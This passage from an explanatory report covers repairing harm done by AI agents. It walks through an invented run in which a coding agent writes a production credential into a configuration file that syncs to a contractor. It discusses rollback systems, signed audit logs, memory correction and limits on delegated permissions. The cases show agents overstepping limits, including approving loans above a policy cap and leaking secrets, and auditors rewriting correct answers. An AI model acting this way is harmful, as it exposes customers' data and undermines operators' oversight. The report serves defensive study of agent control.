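Two of RAC's rules would cause trouble in the invented run. RAC rolls back everything when a repair is necessary, so it would also undo the steps unrelated to the credential. And if it finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that RAC would otherwise raise an error whenever an agent used something like a print command, which has no "unprint". But a disclosure has no compensating tool either, so the rule treats some of the worst effects as harmless. When a high-risk step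 has no compensating tool, the case should go to a person instead.

### Janus

Janus is designed more to prove what happened. It writes each proposal and decision to a signed log before allowing any effect. If an action later needs compensation, an outside auditor can use the log and a public key to check the decisions behind it. Depending on the connection, Janus either holds the tool call itself or relies on the agent's software to obey a refusal.

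Arslan tested repair directly with a lending agent that paid out five approved loans and then failed to send the required notices. Janus identified all five payments as needing compensation, the agent refunded them, and all 15 recorded decisions passed the audit. These five cases, all with the same planned failure, show that the mechanism works but not how reliable it is.

The crash tests are more extensive. A repair can stop halfway, so Arslan killed the coordinating program at every transition in a set of scenarios, including some where failed steps had to be undone and one where a compensation failed. After all 144 kills inside one process and all 81 through the background service, the program resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. When a compensation fails, Janus quarantines the saga instead of treating it as finished.

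Switching to a backup process was less reliable. In one drill, Arslan killed the main process while it was writing to the log, and a backup on the same computer took over, but one confirmed log entry in 40 was lost. If that entry recorded a payment, the backup would have no record that a refund might be due. Janus can also deliver a held call twice if the receiving program crashes at the wrong moment, because its proxy does not pass on the key that lets the receiver detect duplicates. A compensating action needs such a key as much as the original does, because otherwise a customer could get two refunds.

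In a separate experiment, a model handled 50 invented loan applications. The €5,000 lending limit appeared only in Janus's policy, not in the model's instructions, and the model approved six loans above it. An agent without Janus paid all six, while the agent with Janus paid none. A simple fixed rule guaranteed this result, as Arslan acknowledges. The rule relied on the amount the model extracted from each application, and in a replay that approved every loan, Janus paid four whose extracted amount was too low. A complete and genuine log can still contain a wrong fact, and a repair based on that fact will also be wrong.

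### Repairing the credential leak

None of these tests covers a leaked credential, so the following sequence is based on design reasoning rather than test results. The order matters because cleaning up too early can destroy evidence, and the contractor keeps access until the credential is revoked.

| Order | Action | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the log, the old branch and the mirror's access records in a restricted store | Preparation |
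| 2 | Issue a new credential, move the company's services to it and revoke the old one | Compensation |
| 3 | Check whether anyone used the old credential after step 15 | Disclosure, if someone did |
| 4 | Remove the credential from every version in the branch's history | Inverse operation |
| 5 | Replace the branch on the mirror and delete the old versions there | Inverse operation, but only for the mirror |
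| 6 | Correct the agent's notes | Repair of the agent's own records |
| 7 | Audit the whole history again, including the repair | Check before the push |

Saving the evidence should take seconds and must not delay the revocation. Revoking the credential comes before cleaning the branch because only revocation affects the contractor's copy. With the timings assumed earlier, the audit could fail about 20 seconds after the sync. If the revocation then waited 30 minutes for a person's approval, that wait would account for nearly all of the exposure.

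If the company revokes the old credential immediately, any service that still uses it will stop working until it has the new one. A short outage is probably the better choice if the credential gives access to customer data. If it can only read public test data, the company could reasonably move its services to the new credential first.

The company can use the access log to find out what else needs repair. If nobody used the credential, revoking it prevents anyone from using it later. If someone used it to download customer records, replacing the credential doesn't undo the exposure, and the company has to work out whose data was exposed and whom to tell. If the log is incomplete, a person has to decide whether to treat the data as exposed.

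Cleaning the branch means rewriting its history from step 12 onwards. In Git, the identifier of each version depends on the versions before it, so every later version gets a new identifier. The useful work from the other steps remains, but everyone with a copy has to switch to the cleaned branch, because a developer who still has the old one could accidentally merge the credential back in. The repair must clean the company's branch before the mirror, or the next sync could put the credential back in the mirror.

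The contractor may still have a copy of the old branch, which may contain other confidential material that revoking the credential does not protect.

The new audit then has to pass the cleaned branch, not the version that the agent tried to push at step 20.

### Correcting the agent's memory

Repairing a branch is not enough if the agent still has the belief that caused the fault. Suppose the agent saved a note at step 13: "Tests need the production credential in the configuration file." The next time a test fails, it may follow the note and copy the new credential into the same file. Another agent with access to the note could do the same in a different branch.

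Restoring the agent's context to step 11 would remove its memory of the mistake and any knowledge of the repair. The agent could then plan as though the old credential still worked, much as DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to a place he had already reached. Keeping the history and adding a correction that covers what was wrong, what has changed and where the evidence is would be better. RAC's report to the agent has a similar purpose.

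Saved notes are harder to correct because agents make summaries, search indexes and reusable instructions from them, and correcting the original note doesn't update these. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark, MEME, that tests whether memory systems update the entries that depend on a changed one. On two of its task types, the scores were only 3% and 1%.

One repair method in the survey first withdraws everything derived from the bad note. The system then rebuilds those entries and restores them only after checking them and everything they are based on. In the invented run, it would withdraw the note about the configuration file and any summary or test procedure that repeats it. This method requires a record of where each entry came from, which many systems lose when they summarise.

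The survey also covers experiments in which memory kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source. The agents became confident in the conclusion and could not correct it, which was worse than having no memory. Saving the source first solved the problem in those tests. A corrected note should therefore point to the audit finding that replaced it, without including the credential.

Even a correct note may not change what the agent does. In another study in the survey, agents usually violated users' earlier corrections even when they had retrieved them. To fix this, the researchers turned corrections into rules the agent had to satisfy before it could finish an action. For the credential, the step gate could reject any edit that puts a live secret into the configuration file. This rule would work even if one copy of the old note survived.

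### How often systems support repair, and when it does harm

*Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which only 27 (about 6%) have some form of rollback. The share was zero before 2025 and 9.5% among works from 2026. Rollback here can mean restoring a stored fact, compensating for a partly completed task, or undoing an effect in the outside world. The last is rarer still, according to the survey, which found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took. These figures describe a selected set of research papers, so commercial systems may differ.

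A badly designed repair can also make things worse. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) searched for improvements to agent harnesses, the software that controls what a model retrieves, remembers and checks. During development, they tried auditors that re-examined every finished answer and could change it.

| Check | What it changed | Repaired or improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
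| Auditor of answers about agents' tool use | 82 of 120 answers | 5 | 9 |
| Auditor of answers about long conversations | 22 answers | 2 | 6 |
| Auditor of counting and state questions only | Not reported | 6 | 4 |

The auditor that checked answers about tool use, which ran with GPT-4o mini, rewrote more than two-thirds of them. It repaired only five and introduced nine new errors. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the number of pointless rewrites is too large to be chance. Of the six conversation answers that became worse, three were correct answers that the auditor had replaced with vague ones.

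A check on the agent's memory did much better. It compared each new note with the source material before the agent saved it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. The success rates for notes and finished answers are not directly comparable, because correcting a note against its source is a narrower task than deciding whether a whole answer could be better.

These auditors did not repair the effects of real-world actions, and a trajectory audit need not change anything itself. But the results are a good reason to keep the audit's verdict separate from the repair. If an auditor wrongly claims that a file contains a live credential, a person or program can then test the claim before anyone rewrites the branch. If the auditor could rewrite the branch immediately, a false alarm could destroy good work.

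### Who should carry out the repair

The agent that caused a fault has some advantages in repairing it. Its context already contains the relevant files and its reasons for each change, and it can start at once. For an ordinary mistake in a local file, handing off the repair would often take longer than making it.

The main objection is that the agent may make the same mistake again. Chang and Geng argue that models cannot reliably check their own work. Their experiments support this better than their appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove and do not show that a model cannot find an error in its own plan. In a plan for a family dinner, Claude 3.7 left an oven unattended despite an explicit rule against it, and further rounds of planning in the same conversation did not reliably fix such errors. GPT-o1 followed all the rules in the same problem,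 so the weakness varies between models.

Perera and colleagues' tests give some support to separating repair from the agent's reasoning. On the flight task, instructing the agent to recover failed every time, while RAC succeeded twice with the same model. But RAC failed three times with GPT-5.4, so separate software doesn't guarantee a successful repair, especially if it still uses an LLM to choose the compensating actions.

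A sensible division lets the agent propose the repair and make reversible edits in its workspace, while a fixed script carries out compensating actions that the operator has prepared and tested, such as revoking a credential. A person should decide about disclosure and about any repair that might destroy someone else's work.

The authority for these actions should come from the operator, not from the agent on hold. In Tallam's architecture, an agent that acts through a chain of delegation has only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares:

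A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

If the coding agent handed the repair to a second agent, the second agent could do no more than the first, and the hold would stop both from revoking the credential. The operator could instead authorise a separate repair program only to revoke that credential and replace that branch on the mirror. The program would not need permission to publish the release or change the production database.
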